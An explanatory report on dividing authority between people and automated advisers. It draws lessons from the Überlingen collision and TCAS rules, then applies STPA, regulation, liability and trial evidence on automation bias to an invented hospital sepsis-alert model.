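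Engineers at MITRE, a research organisation, had earlier analysed this hazard using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the failures that could cause it. The tree had nearly 300 boxes and covered the pilot and the controller as well as TCAS, but it omitted the conflict and the other factors behind the collision. Leveson thinks such coordination problems are awkward to represent in fault trees, but admits that STPA had an advantage here because its analysis came after the accident.

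Leveson also asks why TCAS did not reverse the Boeing's advisory. The designers had added reversals late in development so that if one crew does not follow its advisory, the other can move out of the way. The recorders show that the Boeing instead got an instruction to descend faster. Its pilot followed the instruction, which took the aircraft towards the Tupolev.

*A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident* (Wong, 2004), a thesis supervised by Leveson, concentrates on the controller and the control room. Wong modelled how conditions there developed over time and made recommendations that agreed with the official ones, plus several new ones. The agreement suggests that investigators can find the same organisational causes without STAMP if they look beyond the last person to make a mistake. The BFU named night-shift staffing and the confused rules for TCAS among the causes.

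### A rule that already existed

Even a pilot who had read every document about TCAS could have been unsure what to do. In a letter to member states, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, quotes its August 1997 training guidance that pilots who get a resolution advisory (RA) and a conflicting instruction from air traffic control "should follow the RA". The Tupolev's pilots had all received TCAS training after that guidance was issued.

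But the BFU found that the international rules, national rules and operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, so one sentence in a training attachment did not settle who had authority. Analysts who find a written rule therefore still have to check every other document a person might have learned from, and ask what that person would do with a few seconds to decide.

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of what the controller says. The present European rule requires this for ACAS, the general name for systems such as TCAS. Under the version that applies in the United Kingdom, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite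 direction, and they must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.

The rule also changes the controller's authority. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is returning to its previous clearance, or after issuing a new clearance that the crew acknowledges.

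Crews have good reasons to prefer TCAS in the last half-minute. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A pilot who looks outside may also be watching the wrong aircraft. The strongest reason is that TCAS coordinates the advisories it gives to the two aircraft. A crew that follows its own judgement instead makes the other crew's advisory unsafe too, as happened to the Boeing.

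### What the precedence rule costs

A rule can establish which source prevails without giving either source the information it lacks. The controller's responsibility for separation ends when the aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory, even if the pilot has not reported it yet. Until the report arrives, the controller may believe they are still responsible and give a contrary instruction. At Überlingen this period lasted at least 23 seconds. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO start work on sending advisories to the controller automatically.

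Leveson points out that once designers require pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, analysts must add "the pilot does not follow the TCAS advisory when a conflict occurs" to the pilot's unsafe control actions and look for its causes.

Pilots often do not follow TCAS advisories. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, specialists at the European air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, describes a study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international pilots' and controllers' associations, IFALPA and IFATCA, puts the opposite responses alone at 34%.

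These figures include pilots who responded slowly. Twelve seconds after the advisory, a much higher share were following it, though almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. In a survey by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries gave a lower estimate, with 15% of advisories not followed and 6% flown the wrong way. The radar figures are probably a more accurate record of what aircraft did, because pilots may not realise that their response was late or too weak.

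How much danger this causes is less clear. In some cases without a correct response, the vertical distance between the aircraft was much smaller at their closest point. But FlightGlobal reports that there were too few of these cases, and too many other influences on the distance, to draw statistically significant conclusions.

In the survey, the main reason for not following an advisory, given for 45% of those not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warned that crews could read some manuals as permission to ignore an advisory on this ground. In STPA terms, the pilot forms a belief about the other aircraft from direct feedback and gives it more weight than the advisory. This can defeat the coordination between the aircraft, although a hospital would want a doctor with independent evidence to weigh it in the same way.

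Other pilots apply the rule too widely. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored the controller after only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display. TCAS has precedence only when it gives a resolution advisory. Controllers may have solved the conflict several minutes in advance, and a pilot who manoeuvres independently before a resolution advisory can disrupt their plan.

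Giving TCAS precedence also doesn't help when it issues no resolution advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with the system out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. IATA has responded to the compliance problem with more measurement, including a plan to add indicators in 2025 of how pilots respond to advisories to its flight-data programme for airlines.

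### From TCAS to learned advisers in aviation

Regulators could give TCAS precedence partly because engineers can inspect its logic. Leveson and university students wrote an executable model of that logic, and by 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration had used the model for ten years to evaluate every change to TCAS before introducing it. A machine-learning adviser has no rules that engineers can read in this way, so the case for requiring people to follow it would depend much more on how well its tests cover the situations in which it will be used.

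In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA grades AI systems by what they do and how much authority remains with the human, whom it calls the end user.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the human gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the human in making a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the human's direction | Full |
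| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the human available if alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Advisory models belong in Level 1. A learned system that marks nearby aircraft on a display would be 1A, and one that suggests a new route to a pilot would be 1B. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and its requirements become stricter as the human's role shrinks. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this work.

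The levels give designers and regulators a common vocabulary, but they cannot replace an analysis of the control structure. A machine-learning version of TCAS that displays "climb" and leaves the pilot to move the controls would function as a 1B system, for which the human has full authority. Under the precedence rule, however, the pilot would have to obey it. Analysts therefore have to check whether airline procedures or a lack of time leave the human with less authority than the level implies.

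Published STPA work on aviation has concentrated on automation that shares the flying and has given less attention to machine-learning advisers for pilots or controllers. *System-Theoretic Requirements Definition for Human Interactions on Future Rotary-Wing Aircraft* (Yoo, Kopeikin and colleagues) applies STPA to helicopters that could fly with or without a pilot and work in teams with other aircraft. A related presentation, *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023), argues that in today's systems a human mostly just supervises an automated controller. Members of a human team also agree on roles and hand authority to one another as the work changes. If an AI assistant did the same, a hazard would arise whenever the pilot and the assistant disagreed about who currently had authority to decide.

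The European SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) covers AI assistants in aviation but uses a different method. Analysts break the human's work into a hierarchy of tasks, divide the tasks between human and machine, and then assess the risks. The consortium simplified the method for people with little training in human factors, aiming for 80% of the results at 20% of the cost. It could help a small team prepare for an STPA, but the consortium warns that it concentrates on people and does not ensure safety on its own.

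### Comparing ways to divide the responsibilities

Before they build anything, designers can also ask who should have authority. Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025), in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, did this for an advanced rotorcraft (the class of aircraft that includes helicopters). They first used STPA to derive the responsibilities that must be met for the aircraft to fly safely. They then compared the benefits and drawbacks, for safety and for the pilot's work, of different ways to allocate those responsibilities to the pilot or the automation.

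The order matters because a designer who begins with "the computer flies and the pilot monitors" has already made the main decision. Starting with responsibilities lets the designer notice when a proposed division leaves one of them unassigned, or assigns it to a pilot who lacks the information to meet it.

*A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) shows the comparison in more detail for urban air traffic (on-demand flights within a city). In one STPA scenario, which resembles the Überlingen collision, air traffic management learns of a possible collision but does not resolve it because it is busy with other conflicts. Poh derives five responsibilities from such scenarios, including preventing conflicts, ensuring that the system has enough capacity, and keeping an up-to-date picture of the airspace.

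Poh then varies who prevents conflicts. In the centralised option, air traffic management changes the aircraft's routes, and in the decentralised one, the aircraft change their own. Analysts carry out STPA on both options and list the loss scenarios that can occur in each. Only scenarios that can occur in one option but not the other help them choose. The options differ in how well the system copes with several conflicts at once, how quickly it responds in crowded airspace, and how vulnerable it is to communication errors.

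Poh identified 19 benefits and drawbacks this way, compared with nine in two earlier publications on the same choice. Five of the 19 were about feedback and other inputs, which the earlier publications had not covered. This is encouraging, but Poh developed the method and did the counting, and a longer list does not guarantee a better choice.

The same comparison works for the invented ward, where managers might be choosing between an alert that leaves the antibiotic order to the doctor and an automatic order that goes through unless the doctor cancels it.

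| Loss scenario | Can it occur if the doctor must order? | Can it occur if the doctor must cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has sepsis, but the doctor is too busy to open the alert | Yes | No |
| The patient has no infection, but the doctor is too busy to open the alert and the drugs go ahead | No | Yes |
| The patient has sepsis without fever, and the model gives no alert | Yes | Yes |

When the doctor is busy, the choice replaces the risk of untreated sepsis with the risk of needless antibiotics. It does not protect the patient without fever, so the managers would have to protect that patient some other way under either arrangement.

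### Why a hospital cannot copy the TCAS rule

Two of the reasons for the TCAS precedence rule do not apply to a similar rule that hospital managers might want, such as "when the doctor and the score disagree, follow the score". No second patient depends on the doctor obeying the alert, and the doctor usually has more than half a minute, which is enough time to gather new evidence.

The rule could still make sense if the model were usually right when the two disagreed. Take the invented rates from the earlier example, in which the model is wrong for 10% of patients and the doctor, working alone, for 12%. If their errors are independent and the decision is a simple yes or no, they disagree about this share of patients:

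0.90 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.108 + 0.088 = 19.6%

The first term covers the patients for whom the model is right, so the model is right in 0.108 / 0.196, or 55%, of the disagreements. A rule to follow the model when the two disagree would be slightly better than a rule to follow the doctor.

Among patients on steroids, the model is wrong for 40%:

0.60 × 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.072 + 0.352 = 42.4%

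When doctors and the model disagree about patients on steroids, the model is right only 17% of the time. A rule requiring doctors to follow the model would therefore make them act on the wrong answer in most of these cases, even though the rule helps on average. It would be better to leave the decision with the doctor and require a second examination after a disagreement, if the patient can safely wait for one.

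### The American test of independent review

In 2016, the US Congress excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies this test.

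To pass, a developer generally has to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show when a patient's data are missing. This would help the doctors in the invented ward, because their screen does not list missing measurements.

The 2026 guidance also relaxes the agency's position on software that gives a single recommendation, which had generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers of such software therefore don't have to invent alternatives that no doctor would choose. However, a single option gives a hurried doctor less reason to compare treatments, so the quality of the explanation matters more.

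The test concerns what the software enables, so an analyst cannot use it to establish that a particular doctor reviewed the basis for its advice, or could have done so. A doctor can check an alert about a penicillin allergy by reading one line of the record. A learned sepsis score combines dozens of measurements. The developer can describe the data and the tests, but the doctor may still be unable to work out why a particular patient got 4%, and would not have time to try with ten alerts in an hour.

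Software that fails the test counts as a device, and the agency can require evidence that it is safe and effective. This protects patients, but it does not solve this problem either, because the doctor has no more time and a better-tested score can still be wrong about a particular patient.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act deals with authority more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

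The second of these duties matters a great deal for the ward. A provider can build a button that dismisses an alert, but only the hospital can ensure that a nurse who presses it will not face discipline. The provider also cannot hire another doctor for the night shift. This split matches the control structure, in which developers control the model and managers control working conditions.

Dividing the duty between the provider and the hospital also creates the kind of boundary Leveson warns about. The provider may assume that the hospital will train staff about patients without fever, while the hospital assumes that the provider has made the model safe for those patients. Analysts can prevent this by naming a person responsible for each part of the duty and asking both organisations to confirm the list.

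*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has delayed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A hospital that installs a sepsis model before the requirements apply must decide for itself who oversees it.

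A hospital that complies with the law may still have only nominal oversight. The law can require that doctors be able to disregard the score, but that is of little use to a doctor without independent evidence. Teaching people about automation bias may also be a weak protection, since Skitka's training reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

### Liability for advice that nobody can check

If a doctor follows a wrong score and the patient dies, a court may ask why the doctor did not notice the error. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that doctors may absorb the blame for errors that began in the software. Because the doctor makes the final decision, courts look first at the doctor's liability. A patient who sues the developer may have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult with a learned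 model. The doctor often cannot see how the model reached its output.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar pattern, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system over which they had only limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and the paper's examples include Air France 447. In STPA terms, such an operator has responsibility without the feedback needed to meet it.

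One reply to the liability argument is that the law already protects doctors who practise normally. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) explains that under US law a doctor who provides the standard of care is generally not liable, even if the AI's advice was better and the patient suffers harm. A doctor who follows unusual advice takes the greater risk. This answers part of the liability argument, but the paper recognises that it also gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its advice in the cases where it could help.

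Jurors may judge doctors less mechanically. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults descriptions of a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it and provided standard care gained no similar advantage. The experiment used short written cases, without lawyers or deliberation, so it is only a rough guide to real trials. If jurors think this way, a doctor who rejects a routine sepsis alert for a good reason faces a greater risk of being found liable than one who follows it.

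The law can also move some of the cost to developers. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. In England, NHS hospitals already pay most negligence claims against their staff, so individual doctors rarely pay. They may still face a disciplinary hearing, which they would probably fear more than a negligence claim.

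Some liability for doctors is useful, because a doctor who could never be at fault for following a score would have less reason to examine the patient. But it is hard to match that liability to what the doctor could have done. If the vital signs on the screen were six hours old and the doctor had time to visit the patient, it is reasonable to ask why the doctor did not visit. If the hospital sent ten alerts in an hour and the screen hid the missing data, the managers and developers had more power to prevent the death than the doctor did. An analyst's record of who had which information, and how much time they had, would help a court distinguish these cases.

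## Writing safety constraints and testing them with users

It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for checking a score only if the hospital has made checking possible. Analysts can help make checking possible by turning each loss scenario into a safety constraint and then testing whether the constraint changes what doctors do.

### From scenario to constraint

When Leveson and Thomas invert an unsafe control action to get a safety constraint, they write "TBD" where engineers still have to supply a number, such as how soon after touchdown the brakes must start. In the ward example, UCA-3 becomes "The doctor must order antibiotics within a set time when a patient has sepsis", and clinicians would have to supply the number of hours.

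A doctor can't always obey this constraint, because the doctor often doesn't know which patients have sepsis. Analysts therefore also write constraints on the causes they found in the loss scenarios. Each constraint should name who or what must comply, depend on a condition they can detect, and set a limit that somebody else can check.

| Applies to | Constraint | Scenario it comes from | How to check it |
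|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C-1: The model gives no score when the latest vital signs are more than four hours old | A low score based on six-hour-old vital signs delays antibiotics [UCA-3] | Enter test patients with vital signs of different ages |
| Display | C-2: The screen shows "no score: connection lost" within five minutes of losing the link to the patient record | The link fails, and the doctor takes the absence of an alert to mean low risk [UCA-1] | Disconnect a test system and time the message |
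| Doctor's procedure | C-3: A doctor who treats a patient for sepsis after an alert records, within an hour, one other illness that could explain the signs and whether it needs a test | The doctor treats for sepsis and misses a blood clot in the lung [UCA-5] | Review 50 such patients' records each month |
| Hospital | C-4: The managers do not switch on a new version until every doctor on the rota has received its expected rate of false alerts | The new version gives more false alerts, and the doctor orders needless tests [UCA-6] | Compare the switch-on date with the dates of the notices |

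The numbers are invented, and choosing them involves trade-offs. If the model stopped giving scores after two hours instead of four, fewer scores would be out of date but more patients would have no score.

A constraint can also create a new scenario. C-1 removes a misleading low score, but a doctor may take the missing score as reassurance, as some clinicians seem to have done in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Analysts therefore repeat the fourth step of STPA and might add C-5: "A nurse measures the patient's vital signs within 30 minutes of the score disappearing."

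The designers of TCAS faced a similar problem. To avoid distracting pilots during takeoff and landing, they let pilots switch off the instructions to climb or descend. They then had to prevent pilots from leaving the instructions off for the rest of the flight.

Leveson and Thomas give priority to constraints that the design enforces. Software can enforce C-1 and C-2 even on the busiest night, but C-3 depends on a doctor who may be treating someone else for cardiac arrest.

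### Replacing "must not over-rely"

As with the similar constraint in the analysis by Hagiwara and colleagues, nobody can tell when "The clinician must not over-rely on the score" applies without already knowing that the score is wrong. The constraint also requires clinicians to be careful without changing anything that makes it hard for them to be careful.

A recent experiment suggests that such instructions achieve little. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 licensed physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnoses and could then revise their own.

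Physicians who read that they held full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% for those who received no statement about responsibility. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.9 to 9.8 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Physicians in another group, who saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% right, 12.5 points more than the group without a statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

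The experiment was small, and its accuracy figures combine cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. The prompts may therefore have helped physicians reject wrong advice, accept correct advice, or both.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver in the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

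For the ward, analysts can replace the instruction with two requirements:

- **Design condition:** When the score disagrees with the doctor's recorded impression, the screen shows the latest measurements with their times and asks which finding decided the matter.
- **Measurable limit:** In a simulation of patients on steroids, doctors follow fewer than 22.5% of wrong outputs and reject no more than 5% of correct ones.

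In this invented example, the model starts to do more harm than good for these patients at 22.5%. Without the limit on rejecting correct outputs, the hospital could pass the test by teaching doctors to ignore the model.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Asking doctors to write down their judgement first keeps it independent of the score. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this order with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4. The physicians diagnosed written cases based on real patients. One group answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise, while the other group saw the analysis first.

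Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75%, then 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result doesn't show that judging first is a bad safeguard. The AI scored about 90% alone, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians lost more than usual by sticking to their own opinions. Even so, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis.

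Having people make their own judgment before they see the advice doesn't reliably protect them from wrong advice either. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, more than 200 dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI support. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was wrong.

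In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first spent slightly longer on each case, an average of 688 seconds compared with 631 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Excluding the six physicians who did not follow the instructions raised the 688-second average to 723. At these rates, a doctor with 20 patients would need about 20 to 30 extra minutes, though writing down an impression of sepsis should take less time than a full diagnosis.

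The model must not receive the doctor's judgement before it gives its own. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it hadn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) addresses the same problem and tests ways to reduce it in simulated exchanges. The sepsis model on the ward should therefore not receive the doctor's recorded impression as an input.

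Having doctors form an opinion before they see the AI's output may also benefit patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants reacted badly to doctors who used diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor formed an opinion first.

### Showing raw data and stating uncertainty

Access to the raw data doesn't always prevent mistakes. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues read each patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray before they saw any prediction, but wrong predictions still made them less accurate.

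The study of call workers in Allegheny County suggests that original records can help, but few trials have directly tested this remedy. The ward should therefore treat raw data as necessary for checking a score, without assuming that doctors will check it. Every added number also takes time to read. The display should probably give priority to the times of the last measurements, because they can show at a glance that a score is outdated.

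The evidence is better for warning doctors about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Three of the six cases contained planted errors. The warnings gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

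Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit may be large or quite small. The trial tested both parts together, so it doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure, the traffic light or the combination helped.

Unlike a model's own uncertainty estimate, the traffic light also uses the outputs of other models. If those models share the first model's weakness, the light may be green for a wrong answer. The hospital would also have to pay for and maintain several models, and too many warnings would annoy doctors.

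### Withholding advice where the model is weak

The ward could stop the model from scoring patients on steroids, for whom it is often wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding wrong predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 50% to 55%. Accuracy remained below the 62% they achieved without AI because withholding the predictions did not reduce missed treatment.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital doesn't know the diagnosis in advance, so its software would probably hide more of the correct predictions and show more of the wrong ones. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a prediction.

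Experience with decision support may reduce the problem. Clinicians who had used it before missed treatment 2 percentage points more often when the model withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. The increase was 13 points for those who hadn't used it. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, which could explain the difference.

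Breast screening offers a more encouraging example from real use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI program labelled a mammogram normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and it also had a "safety net" for suspicious images.

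The review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than without it, and recalled fewer women for further tests. Researchers did not randomly assign women to the two groups, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the result. Radiologists had to read every mammogram whether or not the AI was confident, so they still examined the images when it withheld advice.

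The ward would need a similar guarantee. If the model doesn't score patients on steroids, the managers should require doctors to examine them on a fixed schedule. The screen can then show "not scored: next examination due at 14:00", so the doctor knows what to do and doesn't have to interpret a missing score.

### Independent second readings

A second person made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment, so a second reader on the ward should examine the patient without seeing the score or the first doctor's conclusion.

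AI can sometimes act as the second reader of mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google program on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The program found 54.1% of cancers, including some that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, while the first human reader found 43.7%. In a simulation that replaced the second human reader with the program, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The simulation used past cases, so it can't show how radiologists would have responded when the program's readings differed from theirs.

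British breast screening already uses two readers, so replacing one saves time. The ward has one doctor, so a second examination takes extra time. In the earlier invented example, the doctor and the model disagree about 19.6% of patients. A second doctor who spends fifteen minutes on each disagreement would need 49 hours for every 1,000 patients. The managers might reserve second examinations for patients who are on steroids or already look ill.

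### Practice with planted errors

Doctors could practise on simulated patients, some with wrong scores, and learn afterwards which ones they misjudged. They rarely get this feedback on the ward. There is little direct evidence that such practice works, and related training has had mixed results. Skitka's training helped with only one of the two kinds of error, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians in Pakistan still did worse with faulty advice after their course on AI.

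At the pace of the physicians Everett and colleagues studied, ten practice cases would take nearly two hours. If half the practice scores are wrong but only a tenth are wrong on the ward, doctors may also become too suspicious and start to reject good advice. Trainers can tell doctors about this difference and measure, before and after the session, how often they accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Trainers should never plant errors in real patients' records.

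### A sequence of tests

No remedy has strong enough evidence for the ward to install it and assume it works. A sequence of tests lets the hospital find different problems before they harm many patients.

In **silent running**, the model produces scores that staff don't see. The hospital can check whether data arrive on time, how many alerts each shift would get and which patients the model misses. Researchers ran the Google screening program silently on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites and found that the data differed enough from the earlier data to require a new threshold.

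Silent running also shows which patients the doctors miss on their own. But if the ward admits ten patients with sepsis a month and one in ten takes steroids, six months will include only about six sepsis patients on steroids. The hospital would need older records or data from other hospitals to judge the model's accuracy for this group.

In a **simulation with planted wrong outputs**, doctors use the real screen with invented patients. The planted errors should include missing alerts as well as false ones, and are best taken from the mistakes the model made during silent running. For each patient, half the doctors can see a correct output and the other half a wrong one, as in the study by Atman and colleagues. The hospital most needs to compare doctors' decisions with and without the model, so the simulation should also include a round without it.

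Atman and colleagues suggest that language models can write the cases, which makes large simulations practical. But written cases leave out interruptions and changing symptoms. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, and instead tests an assistant that makes suggestions while the physician is still gathering information. The ward's simulation could also reproduce interruptions, for example by giving a doctor three patients, a ringing phone and an alert at the same time.

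**Limited use.** The hospital switches on the alert for a few shifts or wards, with written conditions for switching it off. In the PRAIM study, radiologists were trained to interpret the AI's recommendations before these were turned on, and the vendor monitored the output during use. A hospital with several wards can randomly choose which ones start first and use the others for comparison.

Improving clinicians' decisions may not improve patients' outcomes. In a 2026 randomised trial in primary care, a generative AI tool improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A pilot on a few wards will usually be too small to detect a change in deaths, so the hospital should also measure delays to antibiotics and needless prescriptions.

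Monitoring needs a named owner, because it fails if nobody has to look at the results. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used STPA to design controls for a program that recommends hiking trails. They realised that their first design had a dashboard but nothing to ensure that someone checked it regularly, or kept checking it after too many notifications. The VA study's call for rule owners addresses the same gap.

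Leveson and Thomas recommend recording each assumption that safety depends on, along with how and when to check it, what to do if it is false, and who is responsible. At Überlingen, safety depended partly on the airline training its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking that the airline did this.

A record for the ward might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
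|---|---|
| Assumption | Nurses measure vital signs at least every four hours |
| How to check | Count the scores that C-1 withholds |
| When to check | Every week, and after any change in staffing |
| Action | If the model withholds more than 5% of scores for two weeks, add nursing time or switch off the alert |
| Owner | The hospital's patient safety lead |

Leveson and Thomas advise choosing the action before the problem appears, because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. They also suggest that the owner may need to be independent of the project's managers.

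### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose doctors follow 30 of 100 planted wrong outputs. If 100 different doctors each saw one, a simple approximation gives this 95% interval for the true rate:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

The true rate is therefore roughly between 21% and 39%. But doctors have habits, so ten decisions by one doctor provide less information than single decisions by ten doctors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by a "design effect":

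D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per doctor, and ρ measures how similar one doctor's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different doctors, and 1 if each doctor always does the same thing. If doctors contribute unequal numbers, m becomes the sum of the squared numbers divided by the total. With an invented ρ of 0.2, the same 30% gives very different intervals:

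| Who made the 100 decisions | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 doctors, one each | 1 | 100 | 21% to 39% |
| 10 doctors, ten each | 2.8 | 36 | 15% to 45% |
| 3 doctors with 25 each, and 25 doctors with one each | 4.6 | 22 | 11% to 49% |

To meet the ward's limit, the whole interval should be below 22.5%. By the same formulas, 100 doctors making one decision each could follow at most 15 wrong outputs in total and still meet the limit, while ten doctors making ten decisions each could follow at most 11. The hospital therefore gains more from adding doctors than from giving the same doctors more cases. This problem also arises in published trials. In the 2025 preprint of *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues based their planned sample size on the number of cases, not physicians, although their analysis allowed for differences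 between physicians.

The limit also depends on how well doctors do without the model. The 22.5% limit is based on them making the wrong decision for 12% of patients on steroids. If they are wrong for 25%, the model does more good than harm as long as they follow fewer than 55% of its wrong outputs, because 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.25. The hospital should first measure this unaided error rate, then set the limit before it sees the simulation results.

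Knowing the unaided rate also keeps the hospital from blaming the model for the doctors' own mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of 120 cases (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 had the pathologist changed from right to wrong. But pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the AI's mistakes led them to abandon at least 31% of their correct diagnoses.

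### Signs that a control is failing

The owner can watch for warning signs in the ward's records, but each one can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors accept an alert within seconds | They order antibiotics without checking the patient | They had already examined the patient and suspected sepsis | Compare the time of the alert with the bedside notes |
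| Doctors and the model agree almost every time | Doctors copy the score | Most cases are easy, and both are usually right | Compare the score with judgements doctors recorded before seeing it |
| Doctors override alerts without giving reasons | They dismiss alerts without reading them | They had an emergency, or the menu didn't include their reason | Ask a sample of doctors the same day |
| Recorded first impressions nearly always match the score | Doctors look at the score before writing | The patients are clearly well or clearly ill | Check when each doctor opened the score |
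| Alerts fall sharply | An update or a broken link has stopped them | Fewer patients have infections | Send a test patient through the system |

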